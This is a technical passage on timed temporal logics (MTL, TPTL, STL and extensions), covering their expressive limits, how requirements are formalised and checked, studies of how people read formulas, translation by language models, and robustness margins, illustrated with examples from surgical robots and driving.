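G (fault → F[0,5] (alarm and F[0,5] failsafe)),

but the second interval starts at the alarm, so the robot may take up to ten seconds. Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) solves this with a freeze operator. The expression "x.φ" starts a stopwatch x and then evaluates φ, in which predicates can compare x with a constant:

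G (fault → x.F (alarm and F (failsafe and x ≤ 5))).

Around 1990, logicians conjectured that MTL had no equivalent of this formula. Fifteen years later, Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey showed that for continuous signals it does. Scaled to five seconds, their translation of the part after the arrow requires at least one of the following:

- F[0,2.5] alarm and F[2.5,5] failsafe
- F[0,2.5] (alarm and F[0,2.5] failsafe)
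- F[0,2.5] (F[0,2.5] alarm and F[2.5,2.5] failsafe)

The first formula covers runs where the alarm comes in the first half of the five seconds and failsafe mode in the second half, and the next covers runs where both come in the first half. If both come in the second half, the last formula holds exactly 2.5 seconds before the robot enters failsafe mode. Nothing needs to happen at that moment, so a timed word may have no snapshot there. Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey proved that over timed words no MTL formula with only future operators can express the requirement. For every nesting depth and time step, they constructed two nearly identical runs, only one of which has the required order. No formula up to that depth whose constants are multiples of that step can distinguish the two runs. Since every formula has some depth and some step, none can express the requirement.

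Operators that refer to the past sometimes help. If no alarm sounded before the fault, F[0,5] (failsafe and O alarm) establishes the order by looking back from the failsafe mode for an alarm. This no longer works if the alarm and then the failsafe mode must both come between one and two seconds after the fault, because an alarm that sounded too early would also satisfy O alarm. *Generalizing Non-punctuality for Timed Temporal Logic* (2021) gives a requirement of this form as an example of what MTL cannot express even with past operators. Pandya and Shah had proved more generally, in *On Expressive Powers of Timed Logics* (2011), that MTL with past operators is still less expressive than TPTL over timed words.

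For continuous signals, Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey needed a different property to separate the logics. In a surgical version, the last command from the console within one second must be "stop" and not "move":

x.F (stop and x ≤ 1 and G (x ≤ 1 → not move)).

With future operators alone, MTL cannot express the requirement that, exactly one second from now, a stop has occurred and no move has followed it. With past operators, it can be written as F[1,1] ((not move) S stop), where S means "since" and is evaluated at the one-second mark.

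Hunter and colleagues proved that, over continuous signals, MTL with past operators and fractional constants can express everything that first-order logic can say about order and fixed distances in time. That includes any statement built from "there is a moment", "at every moment", "earlier than" and "exactly q seconds later", where q is a fraction. TPTL therefore adds no expressive power in this setting. The fractions are essential because, with whole-number intervals, no MTL formula can state that p occurs twice within the next time unit. With halves, a formula can list the cases: both in the first half, both in the second, or one in each. Earlier work by Prabhakar and D'Souza implies that the result fails over timed words, but Ho and colleagues restored it by adding more general versions of "until" and "since".

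The stopwatch makes it harder to keep the logic decidable. Forbidding single-point intervals does not make TPTL decidable, because "x ≥ 1" and "x ≤ 1" together fix an exact delay. Another version of the 2021 paper, *Generalizing Non-Punctuality for Timed Temporal Logic with Freeze Quantifiers*, restores decidability for formulas with one clock by using a stricter rule. Among the intervals that constrain the same stopwatch reading, none may begin where it or another one ends. The requirement for an alarm and then a failsafe mode between one and two seconds after the fault obeys this rule, since both constraints use the interval [1,2].

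### A tremor in the instrument tip

The first-order result concerns statements that are true or false at each moment. A limit on tremor requires comparing a signal's value at one moment with its value at another, and the result doesn't cover such comparisons.

Boufaied and colleagues sorted requirements about signals into types and compared three languages: STL, STL*, and signal first-order logic (SFO). STL* can store a signal's value for later comparison. SFO has variables for times and values, and can express every type in their taxonomy. The table shows how much of the taxonomy STL can express, with examples adapted to a surgical instrument.

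| Type | Example | In STL |
|---|---|---|
| Value limit | The force stays below 3 from second 2 to second 6 | Yes |
| Spike | The force rises by more than 2 and falls back within a second | The rise and fall, if the rate of change is available as a signal, but not the height |
| Oscillation | The tip swings back and forth by more than 0.1 mm | Alternating peaks and troughs, if rates of change are available, but not the size of the swing |
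| Rise time | The tip reaches its target within 8 seconds of a command | Yes |
| Steady rise | The same, without ever moving backwards | Not by comparing positions |
| Overshoot | After reaching the target, the tip goes at most 2 mm past it for 6 seconds | Yes, for a fixed target |
| Functional relation | Two instruments stay at least 5 mm apart | Yes, if their distance is available as a signal |
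| Order relation | A spike in force leads to a lower speed within 10 seconds | Only if STL can express both the cause and the effect |

Falling and undershooting signals work the same way as rising and overshooting ones. A steady rise can be expressed with a simple workaround that Boufaied and colleagues do not list. If the tip's speed is available as a signal, (speed > 0) U[0,8] (position ≥ 2) requires the tip to move forward until it reaches a target at 2 mm. Functional relations are easier to express in versions of STL whose predicates may combine several signals, because the distance can then be calculated inside the predicate.

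The overshoot formula in the taxonomy can miss an overshoot, and switching to another language would not fix this. It requires only that the signal reaches its target at some moment after a command and then stays within the limit. A tip that shoots far past the target, returns and crosses it again gently would still satisfy the formula. To rule this out, an engineer can use G instead of F to apply the limit after every crossing, and separately require that the tip reaches the target.

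For the tremor, suppose that the tip may not swing by more than 0.1 mm within 0.1 seconds. A formula such as G (|position − target| ≤ 0.05) works while the instrument should stay still, but fails as soon as the surgeon moves it deliberately. Boufaied and colleagues discuss a formula from automotive control that uses the rate of change instead. Applied to the tip, it would forbid fast reversals:

G not (speed > 1 and F[0,0.1] (speed < −1)),

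with speed in millimetres per second. This doesn't measure the size of the swing. Reversals of a hundredth and of a tenth of a millimetre can both exceed these speeds, so the formula would reject both. In an example by Boufaied and colleagues, the same kind of formula accepts a signal as having a spike of height 2 although its peak is lower.

STL* can express the size. If "v." stores the tip's current position as v, the rule becomes

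G not (trough and v.F[0,0.1] (peak and position − v > 0.1)).

Troughs and peaks are moments when the speed is zero, with positive acceleration at a trough and negative acceleration at a peak. In sampled data the speed is rarely exactly zero, so a program has to look for a change of sign. Boufaied and colleagues use STL* formulas to specify a whole oscillation with a given period, but they have to assume that the oscillation is regular and its period known, which they consider unrealistic.

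The extra expressive power makes checking slower. The time to check an STL* formula grows exponentially with the number of nested storage operators, although the tremor rule has only one. The worst-case bound for SFO is far higher, and Boufaied and colleagues knew of no tool for it. Some of them later built SB-TemPsy, a language and checker restricted to the types in the taxonomy. Its checking time is polynomial in the length of the trace.

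Engineers can also compute the tremor in a separate program and keep the formula simple, as in G (tremor ≤ 0.1). The verdict then depends on that program as much as on the formula, because two filters can extract different tremors from the same movement. The same approach suits limits on vibration within a frequency band, which the taxonomy leaves out.

How often these limits of the logic matter depends on the requirements. Boufaied and colleagues classified 41 requirements for a satellite's attitude control system. Seventeen were functional relations, 15 were order relations and seven were simple value limits. One was mainly about a spike and one about an oscillation, and neither limited the spike's height or the oscillation's amplitude. A surgical robot may well need limits on height or amplitude more often than a satellite does.

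### Counts and totals

A driving rule might allow at most three hard brakings an hour. A vehicle breaks this rule if four hard brakings begin within 3600 seconds. If "onset" marks the moment at which each one begins, TPTL can express the rule as

G not x.(onset and F (onset and F (onset and F (onset and x ≤ 3600)))).

Here F must mean "at some strictly later moment", because otherwise a single onset would count four times. The part after "not" uses F as its only temporal operator, and Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey proved that MTL can express every such TPTL formula over continuous signals. But their translation enumerates the possible orders and positions of the events, so the resulting formula grows exponentially.

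In continuous time, no MTL formula can express the rule that the force on a patient's tissue may exceed 10 for no more than two seconds in total in any minute. If the force exceeds 10 twice in a minute, the time allowed for the second excess depends on the exact length of the first. For example, an excess of 0.71 seconds leaves 1.29 seconds for the next. An MTL formula can compare the time between two moments with a fixed duration, but it cannot add two such times, and no finite list of cases covers all the combinations.

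Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, state that STL cannot express totals in sampled data either. This claim is too strong for a window of fixed length. At ten samples per second, a minute has 600 samples, of which at most 20 may exceed the limit. A formula could list every set of 21 samples and forbid all 21 from exceeding it, although there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such sets. Reusing repeated parts, such as "at least five of the remaining samples are too high", can reduce this to roughly 12,600 subformulas. A computer could evaluate the result, but nobody could review it, and every change of sampling rate would require a new formula.

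Chen and colleagues add an operator that counts. In a notation adapted to the one used here, C[a,b;n] φ holds if φ is true at n or more of the samples in the interval. To set an upper limit on one condition, an engineer sets a lower limit on its opposite, so the force rule becomes

G C[0,599;580] (force ≤ 10).

The same operator limits the number of hard brakings. With ten samples per second and a signal, onset, that is true for one sample at the start of each hard braking, the rule is G not C[0,35999;4] onset.

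Including both ends of an interval can make a formula allow one bad sample too many. Chen and colleagues formalise a power grid standard that allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. Their samples are 0.1 milliseconds apart, and their formula requires 599,984 acceptable samples in the interval from 0 to 600,000. Because that interval includes both ends, it contains 600,001 samples, so the formula allows 17 bad ones, or 1.7 milliseconds instead of 1.6.

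The operator's robustness value is also defined, as the n-th largest margin in the window. In one example, a signal must exceed 1 at four or more of seven samples. Its margins are 1, −4, −5, 6, −6, −2 and −1. The fourth largest is −2, so the signal violates the requirement and would still violate it if every value changed by less than 2.

One of the paper's requirements for an artificial pancreas is that a patient's blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL for a total of less than 360 minutes a day, or a quarter of the day. In a simulated day, it exceeded that level for three periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The total of 380 minutes broke the limit, although no single period did.

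The monitor evaluates the operator on live data by keeping the n largest values in the window apart from the rest, and the work per new sample grows only logarithmically with the window size. Chen and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated runs of a power grid and 100 of the artificial pancreas, stopping each run once the verdict was certain. For the complete grid requirement, this cut simulation time from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds, while monitoring took about 200 seconds. For the combined glucose requirement over 24 hours, it saved about 1.5 seconds of simulation, but monitoring took 92 seconds. Stopping early therefore saves time overall only if the simulation is slow. On a real device, 92 seconds of computing for 100 days of data would be negligible.

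### Two runs and many cars

An MTL formula describes one trace, but some requirements compare several. For example, if a surgeon gives a robot nearly the same commands twice, the instrument should follow nearly the same path. Logicians call such requirements hyperproperties. HyperSTL, an extension of STL, adds the phrases "for every run" and "for some run" in front of a formula and labels each signal with the run it belongs to:

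for all runs 1 and 2: G (|command₁ − command₂| ≤ 0.1) → G (|tip₁ − tip₂| ≤ 0.5).

Without the extension, an engineer can merge two recordings into one trace with twice as many signals and check the part after the colon in ordinary STL. A thousand recordings make 499,500 pairs, so checking every pair takes much longer than checking each recording once, although each check is easy. The recordings also have to start at corresponding moments, or a harmless half-second delay will look like a difference in position.

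Requirements with "for some run" are harder to test. Suppose that for every run in which the needle misses its target, there must be another run from the same starting position in which it hits. One recorded hit shows that the requirement is met for that position. Without one, the recordings cannot show that the requirement fails, because the needle might have hit in an unrecorded run.

Cars enter and leave a scene, but STL works with a fixed list of signals. The cut-in formula has a single signal, "gap", which is usually the distance to whichever car is directly ahead. Suppose car A cuts in at 14 metres and changes lanes again two seconds later, and the next car is 40 metres away. The signal jumps to 40 and the formula holds, although the ego vehicle never reacted. To judge the ego vehicle's response to car A, an engineer has to track that particular car.

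If the sensors track at most 20 cars, the engineer can write 20 copies of the rule, one for each tracking slot. A rule about pairs of cars needs 190 copies, or 380 if it matters which car is which. The copies also give wrong verdicts if the tracker reuses a slot for a new car before the deadline for the old one has passed. Metric first-order temporal logic avoids the copies by letting a formula range over objects:

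G for every car c: (cut-in(c) → F[0,3] (gap(c) ≥ 25)).

The letter c refers to the same car on both sides of the arrow, even as other cars appear and disappear. The engineer still has to decide what the rule requires if car c disappears within the three seconds, because gap(c) then has no value. Replacing the last part with F[0,3] (gap(c) ≥ 25 or gone(c)) excuses the ego vehicle when the other car leaves, but also when the sensors stop detecting a car that is still there.

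## Turning written requirements into formulas

Even when MTL can express a requirement, its wording rarely determines the formula completely. An engineer has to decide which signals the requirement refers to, which thresholds to use, what triggers and ends the obligation, and when its time limit starts running. Two careful engineers can decide differently, so that the same run satisfies one's formula and violates the other's.

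### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose a hospital requires that if a surgical robot presses too hard on tissue, it must back off within two seconds. The questions this requirement leaves open are typical.

| Decision | Open question | Choice for this example |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Does "back off" refer to the instrument's position or to the force? | Either is defensible |
| Thresholds | How much force is "too hard"? | More than 10 |
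| Trigger | Does a very brief spike count? | Yes |
| Clock | Do the two seconds start when the force passes the limit or when the controller detects it? | When the force passes the limit |
| End | Must the robot still withdraw if the force drops by itself? | Depends on the meaning of "back off" |

If "back off" means leaving the tissue, and "distance" is the gap in millimetres between the instrument's tip and the tissue, the formula could be

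G (force > 10 → F[0,2] (distance ≥ 5)).

If it only means easing the pressure, the formula is

G (force > 10 → F[0,2] (force ≤ 10)),

which forbids the force from staying above 10 for two seconds at a stretch. Suppose the force passes 10 at second 12 as the patient breathes in, and drops to 6 at second 12.8 as the patient breathes out, while the instrument stays where it is. This run violates the first formula and satisfies the second. A safety engineer might prefer the first, because a falling force doesn't show that the robot reacted. A surgeon might prefer the second, because an instrument that retracts after every brief touch could disrupt a delicate step. As with the cut-in rule, a team that wants a lasting retreat has to add a duration.

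For traffic rules, the written requirement comes from a statute. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes work in which legal experts help to validate the formal version.

### Drawing a formula instead of writing it

Hoxha and colleagues designed the drawing tool ViSpec for people without training in logic. The user builds a requirement from templates. For each template, they pick a temporal operator by a plain name, such as "Always" or "Eventually Always", fill in the time limits in a ready-made sentence, and choose whether the signal should be above or below a threshold. The tool then draws several signals that fit these choices, and the user selects one.

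Time runs from left to right on the screen. Placing one template below another means "if the first, then the second", and a bold box around both means that both must hold. Indenting the lower template starts its clock when the upper condition is true, instead of at time zero. The tool translates each drawing into exactly one MTL formula. To keep the tool simple, Hoxha and colleagues left out "until" and limited each template to a single signal.

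They tested ViSpec with twenty students at Arizona State University and ten engineers from industry in the Phoenix area. Most of the students came from engineering and had little or no experience with requirements. The engineers had worked with requirements, though not necessarily in formal logic. After a 90-second tutorial, each person had up to 45 minutes to formalise ten sentences about a car's speed and engine speed. Experts in formal methods then graded the formulas on this scale:

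- 5: completely accurate
- 4: inaccurate, but automatic debugging tools could help to improve it
- 3: inaccurate, but an expert could easily correct it
- 2: mostly inaccurate
- 1: totally inaccurate

The students' mean grade was 4.43 and the engineers' was 4.76, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0024). Both means were well above 3, the threshold Hoxha and colleagues had chosen for acceptable accuracy.

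Task 9 produced the most errors. It requires the speed to go over 80 at some point in the first 40 seconds, and the engine speed to be over 4000 for the 30 seconds after that. Task 7 has almost the same wording but begins with "if", so it needs an implication where task 9 needs a conjunction. ViSpec marks this difference with a bold box, and Hoxha and colleagues concluded that their tutorial should explain it better. Task 9 was also the only task on which the engineers did significantly better than the students (p = 0.016). But the paper lists separate tests for seven tasks, and this result would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

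The mean scores can be high even if many formulas contain errors. A mean of 4.43 could come from one formula in seven being totally inaccurate and the rest perfect, or from more than half of the formulas containing an error that lowers the score to 4. The study also had no comparison group writing MTL by hand, so it shows that people can use ViSpec fairly well but not that they do better with it than without it. Hoxha and colleagues thought it safe to assume, from informal experience, that people without training cannot write accurate MTL by hand, and they left the question of whether engineers can to future work.

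The time subjects spent on a step did not correlate with whether they got it right. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that the subjects were unaware of their mistakes, since people who notice a problem would probably slow down. This evidence is indirect, but later experiments that asked people how confident they were support the same conclusion.

### How well people understand formulas

Many researchers recommend temporal logic partly because they think people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers that claimed this advantage and found that none had tested it on people other than their authors. They then tested it on 62 adults, most from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

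The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a set of STL constraints on the blue team's movements, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the constraints wins.
- No plan can meet the constraints.
- Some plan meets the constraints but loses.

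Someone reviewing a safety formula has to judge whether it permits any behaviour that it should forbid.

Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45% of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But the constraints guaranteed a win in half of the cases in the pool, so always choosing the first answer would have given about 50%, which is above the participants' average.

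Participants tended to approve the constraints, so they were usually right when the constraints guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the constraints allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety review, the same habit would lead people to approve formulas that permit accidents.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between cases that showed the raw formula, an indented English version or a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the low scores. Participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

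*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better when they have to draw example runs. The 55 participants judged ten sets of constraints in a similar game, with only two possible answers. Some answered directly, while others first had to draw runs that met the constraints, either three that won or one that lost. For one group, a program checked each drawing against the constraints.

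| Condition | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Excluding eight people who had given up on the task, the overall mean was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The overall scores of the two experiments are not directly comparable because the experiments offered different numbers of answers.

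The drawings help explain the errors. In the group without feedback, 34% of the drawn runs broke the constraints, so some people misread the formula itself. But when the constraints allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn runs that met the constraints. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but missed the run that led to a loss. One participant took a more useful approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do something similar by showing reviewers varied runs that only just satisfy the formula.

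Both experiments used an abstract game and people who were new to the task, so the scores do not predict how engineers would do with a system they know well. In an earlier study of LTL by Greenman and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues re-analysed, participants had the easier task of judging whether one given trace satisfies a formula. They already knew some LTL and scored higher, but they also found mismatches harder to recognise than matches. They tended to do well at translating LTL into English, but made many more mistakes translating English into LTL, which is the direction that matters for writing requirements.

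*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates signals satisfying a formula so that the person who wrote it can look for any they did not mean to allow. The researchers used it to correct their own driving formulas and found it useful even for people with a background in logic.

### Automatic checks on the formula

A program can find some mistakes in a formula without a recording or model of the machine. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes three such checks, which run in order.

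The validity check looks for formulas that no run can satisfy and formulas that every run satisfies. Task 3 in the ViSpec study asks for the speed to go over 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and to stay above 100 for 20 seconds. In a separate online survey, a person with a background in formal logic translated a nearly identical sentence as

F[0,30] (speed > 100 → G[0,20] (speed > 100)).

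Every run satisfies this formula. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the implication holds at that moment because its condition is false. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the implication holds at time zero. A ViSpec user made the same mistake. Replacing the arrow with "and" gives the intended requirement.

The redundancy check looks for requirements that follow from the others. For task 3, another ViSpec user produced

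F[0,30] (speed > 100) and F[0,20] (speed > 100).

The first part of the formula is redundant, because a speed that exceeds 100 within 20 seconds also does so within 30. Deleting that part would not fix the error, since the formula still wouldn't require the speed to stay high, but the warning gives the user a reason to recheck the formula.

The vacuity check looks for parts of a formula that don't affect whether it holds. In F[0,10] (speed > 100 or F[0,10] (speed > 80)), "speed > 100" is unnecessary because any speed above 100 is also above 80. Detecting this depends on how the predicates are related, so the program first divides the speeds into separate ranges, such as "above 100" and "above 80 but at most 100". It then replaces one predicate at a time with "false" and tests whether the original formula implies the changed one.

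All three checks reduce to satisfiability. A formula φ is true of every run if "not φ" is unsatisfiable, and φ implies ψ if "φ and not ψ" is unsatisfiable. Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the checks to 87 formulas from the ViSpec study. Five failed the validity check, nine of the rest failed the redundancy check, and five of those remaining failed the vacuity check, for a total of 19 formulas, or 22%. This rate covers only the 87 formulas checked, while the whole study, with thirty people doing ten tasks each, would produce up to 300.

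Most checks were quick, but one formula took 11 hours. When G is a formula's only temporal operator, removing the time intervals makes the formula stricter, so the original is satisfiable if the version without intervals is. Checking the version without intervals was 36 to 333 times faster in the eight examples that Dokhanchi and colleagues list.

### Requirements that contradict each other

Conflicts between requirements can be hard to see. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSAT*, give an example with three rules for an irrigation controller, where time runs in whole units:

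1. G[0,100] F[10,40] (flow ≥ 50)
2. G[0,120] (flow ≥ 50 → F[0,10] G[0,30] (flow < 5))
3. G[0,120] (flow < 100)

For every moment in the first 100 time units, rule 1 requires watering at some point between 10 and 40 units later. Rule 2 requires a dry period of 30 units to start within 10 units after any watering. The two rules cannot both hold, though each seems reasonable. Rule 1 requires watering at some point between units 10 and 40, so by rule 2 a dry period starts at some unit s between 10 and 50 and lasts until s + 30. But rule 1, applied at unit s − 10, requires watering between s and s + 30, which is exactly the dry period. Shortening the dry period by one unit would remove the conflict.

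The STLSat tool found the contradiction in under a second and identified rules 1 and 2 as its cause. As with the earlier rules about faults and alarms, an engineer may have to add the assumption that a trigger occurs, or such a tool will miss the conflict.

The checkers can be wrong as well. Zamponi and colleagues found that an earlier solver, which two of them had helped to develop, accepted the contradictory formula

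G[0,5] (x ≥ 0 or G[2,2] (x ≥ 0)) and G[3,5] (x < 0).

Because x has to be negative at time 3, the first part of the formula can hold only if x is at least 0 at time 5. But x has to be negative at time 5 too. To run faster, the solver skipped from time 3 to time 5, which moved the requirement for time 5 to time 7, where it caused no conflict. Zamponi and colleagues proved that their new procedure gives the right answer for every formula with bounded intervals in discrete time.

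### When the trigger never occurs

A formula can pass all these checks and still hold vacuously on a particular recording. To find such cases, Dokhanchi and colleagues test a second formula, which is true only if the trigger never occurs. For G[0,5] (request → F[0,10] answer), the second formula is G[0,5] (not request). If it holds on a recording, the original formula holds vacuously. When one rule is nested in another, the program adds up the intervals to find the period in which each trigger matters.

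They applied this test to simulated runs of a car's automatic transmission. One rule forbids the transmission from leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of shifting into it. In 1,994 of 2,000 runs, the rule's trigger never occurred, so only six runs tested the rule, even if a team counted the others as passes. For two other rules, the trigger never occurred in 1,989 and 1,996 of the 2,000 runs.

One of these rules also shows what the checks miss. It says that the car exceeds a speed of 80 within 10 seconds and that from then on the engine speed stays below 4500. The formula, which Dokhanchi and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, is

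F[0,10] (speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] (rpm ≤ 4500)).

The arrow should again be an "and", because a car that starts from a standstill satisfies the formula at time zero, whatever it does afterwards. The formula still passes the validity, redundancy and vacuity checks. A car that starts above 80 and stays there for 10 seconds can violate it, so the formula is not true of every run, and both predicates can affect the verdict. The test for missing triggers flagged 1,996 runs because the car had not reached 80 in time, but the formula would be wrong even if every car had done so.

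### Translation by language models

Large language models can now draft formulas from ordinary sentences. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) describes an early system for driving. The system uses worked examples to guide a language model step by step in translating a traffic rule into MTL, and leaves the final decision to a person. The paper reports high accuracy on a small collection of traffic rules.

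Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small open model to translate requirements into STL. The model interprets the sentence but leaves the arithmetic to ordinary programs. If a requirement says that within half an hour an aircraft must be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more, these programs convert the units to seconds, metres and metres per second, and the model assembles

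F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89).

Ye and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by comparing each formula with a reference. "Format accuracy" covers only the arrangement of operators, not the predicates or numbers. "Formula accuracy" requires everything to match, except that parts joined by "and" or "or" may appear in any order and numbers may differ by up to 0.1.

Ye and colleagues used two collections of requirements. The first, DeepSTL, consists of English sentences generated from a grammar. On this collection, formula accuracy was 20% for the original DeepSTL system from 2022, 45% for a system from 2025, 60% for another from 2026, and 81% for a version of ReasonSTL that answers directly without using tools. The second, STL-Bench, which Ye and colleagues built, is harder. Its requirements are in English and Chinese, and most need a calculation. People also judged 100 answers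 in each language by their meaning, and a further test used about 200 requirements that people wrote without templates.

| Model | DeepSTL | STL-Bench (English), exact match | STL-Bench (English), judged by people | Requirements written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 81% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 31% | 50% | 51% |

On STL-Bench, ReasonSTL's large lead under exact matching disappears when people judge the answers. Exact matching had counted as wrong many of the commercial models' formulas that had the right meaning but were written differently. On the requirements written by people, the three models are too close to rank with only about 200 examples. All three got nearly half of the requirements wrong. These figures are for models from the first half of 2026.

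Most of ReasonSTL's errors on the English part of STL-Bench were in the structure of the formula. Format accuracy was 56% and formula accuracy 51%, so only about 5% of its answers had the right arrangement of operators but a wrong predicate or number. A grammar check alone can miss structural errors. For instance, replacing "and" with an arrow in task 3 gives a valid STL formula that every run satisfies.

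A translation can also match the reference and still be wrong. A tolerance of 0.1 is harmless for a deadline of 1,800 seconds, but it would let a window of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds match the simulated heart's response window of 0.18 to 0.24 seconds. The reference contains only one reading of each sentence, so a benchmark can reject other reasonable readings. In STL-Bench, "rises above" normally means that the signal is above the threshold, and it means a crossing only if the sentence explicitly describes a change. A model that translates "rises above 80" as a crossing can therefore lose the point. A benchmark that included the rule about backing off would count one of the rule's two defensible formulas as an error.

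*TR2MTL* envisages having a person approve each draft. This is sensible, but the comprehension experiments suggest that reviewers will miss many errors, especially in formulas that permit too much. Siu and colleagues propose asking reviewers to choose the right formula from several candidates, so that they cannot simply approve the only one shown, and displaying example runs next to each formula. Neither idea had been tested when they wrote.

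### Formulas from recorded behaviour

When no written requirement exists, a program can search for a formula that fits recorded behaviour. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys methods that do this for LTL. The usual task is to find the smallest formula that holds on every example of good behaviour and fails on every example of bad behaviour. One method uses a logic solver to check whether any formula of size one fits, then any of size two, and so on.

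The size limit matters because a long formula can list the differences between the recorded examples, which classifies them all correctly but is little help in classifying new ones. Bad examples matter too, but they can be scarce because obtaining one could mean injuring a patient. With only good examples, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which permits everything. Some methods therefore look for the strictest formula of limited size that still allows every good example.

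A formula inferred from recorded drives can be stricter than safety requires. If every recorded driver happened to keep at least 30 metres from the car ahead, the program might output G (gap ≥ 30), although 25 metres would have been safe. An engineer still has to decide whether the pattern is a requirement or only a description of the drives in the sample.

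## Measuring how close a behaviour comes to violation

A program can calculate a run's robustness, the signed margin by which the run satisfies or violates a formula. Fainekos and Pappas defined robustness for MTL using minima and maxima. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives, but according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the min-max version is still the most common in testing and monitoring.

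### From predicates to whole formulas

The calculation starts with a signed distance for each predicate. If the predicate is true, its robustness is the distance to the nearest value that would make it false. If it is false, its robustness is minus the distance to the nearest value that would make it true. For "gap ≥ 20" this is simply the gap minus 20, so a gap of 26 metres gives 6 and a gap of 17 metres gives −3. The operators then combine these numbers:

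| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| φ → ψ | the larger of "not φ" and ψ |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ in the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ in the interval |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each moment in the interval, the smaller of ψ at that moment and the lowest earlier value of φ; then the largest of these results |

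We can illustrate the rule for "until" with the surgical formula (force ≤ 2) U[0,10] aligned, assuming that the needle counts as aligned when its angle is off by at most 5 degrees.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Force margin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Angle error | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Alignment margin | −7 | −4 | 1 | 4 |
| Lowest earlier force margin | none | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
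| Smaller of the last two rows | −7 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The robustness is the largest number in the last row, 0.5. Later moments cannot raise it, because the force margin is already negative at second 3.

### A margin of one metre

The next example is a driving rule. Whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 metres, it must return to at least 20 metres within three seconds:

G[0,7] (gap < 20 → F[0,3] (gap ≥ 20))

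The horizon is 10 seconds, which the following invented recording just covers.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 26 | 23 | 19 | 17 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Gap − 20 | 6 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| F[0,3] (gap ≥ 20) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | | | |

Each entry in the last row is the largest value of "gap − 20" from that second to three seconds later. At second 2, for example, the program compares −1, −3, −2 and 1, and keeps 1. The arrow takes the larger of this number and the robustness of "not (gap < 20)", which is the current value of "gap − 20". The three-second window already includes the current value, so the arrow changes nothing here, and G[0,7] F[0,3] (gap ≥ 20) is an equivalent formula. G takes the smallest number in the row, which is 1, at second 2, so the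 run satisfies the rule with a robustness of +1 metre.

Suppose the recovery comes one second later, so the gap is still 18 metres at second 5 and reaches 21 metres at second 6. The four values that count at second 2 become −1, −3, −2 and −2. The largest is −1, so the robustness of the whole formula is −1 and the run violates the rule.

### What the margin guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that if the robustness is not zero, any signal that always differs from the measured one by less than the margin gets the same verdict. Each gap in the original recording could therefore change by any amount less than a metre, and the run would still satisfy the rule. If the distance sensor's error is always below one metre, the true gaps at the sampling moments satisfy the rule too.

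*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) explains why this works. If every gap changes by less than a metre, so does every predicate's margin. The minimum or maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than the number that changes most. The result for the whole formula therefore also changes by less than a metre, so it cannot fall from +1 to zero.

The theorem does not determine whether a requirement holds when its robustness is exactly zero. At a gap of 20 metres, "gap ≥ 20" is true and "gap > 20" is false, but both have a robustness of zero.

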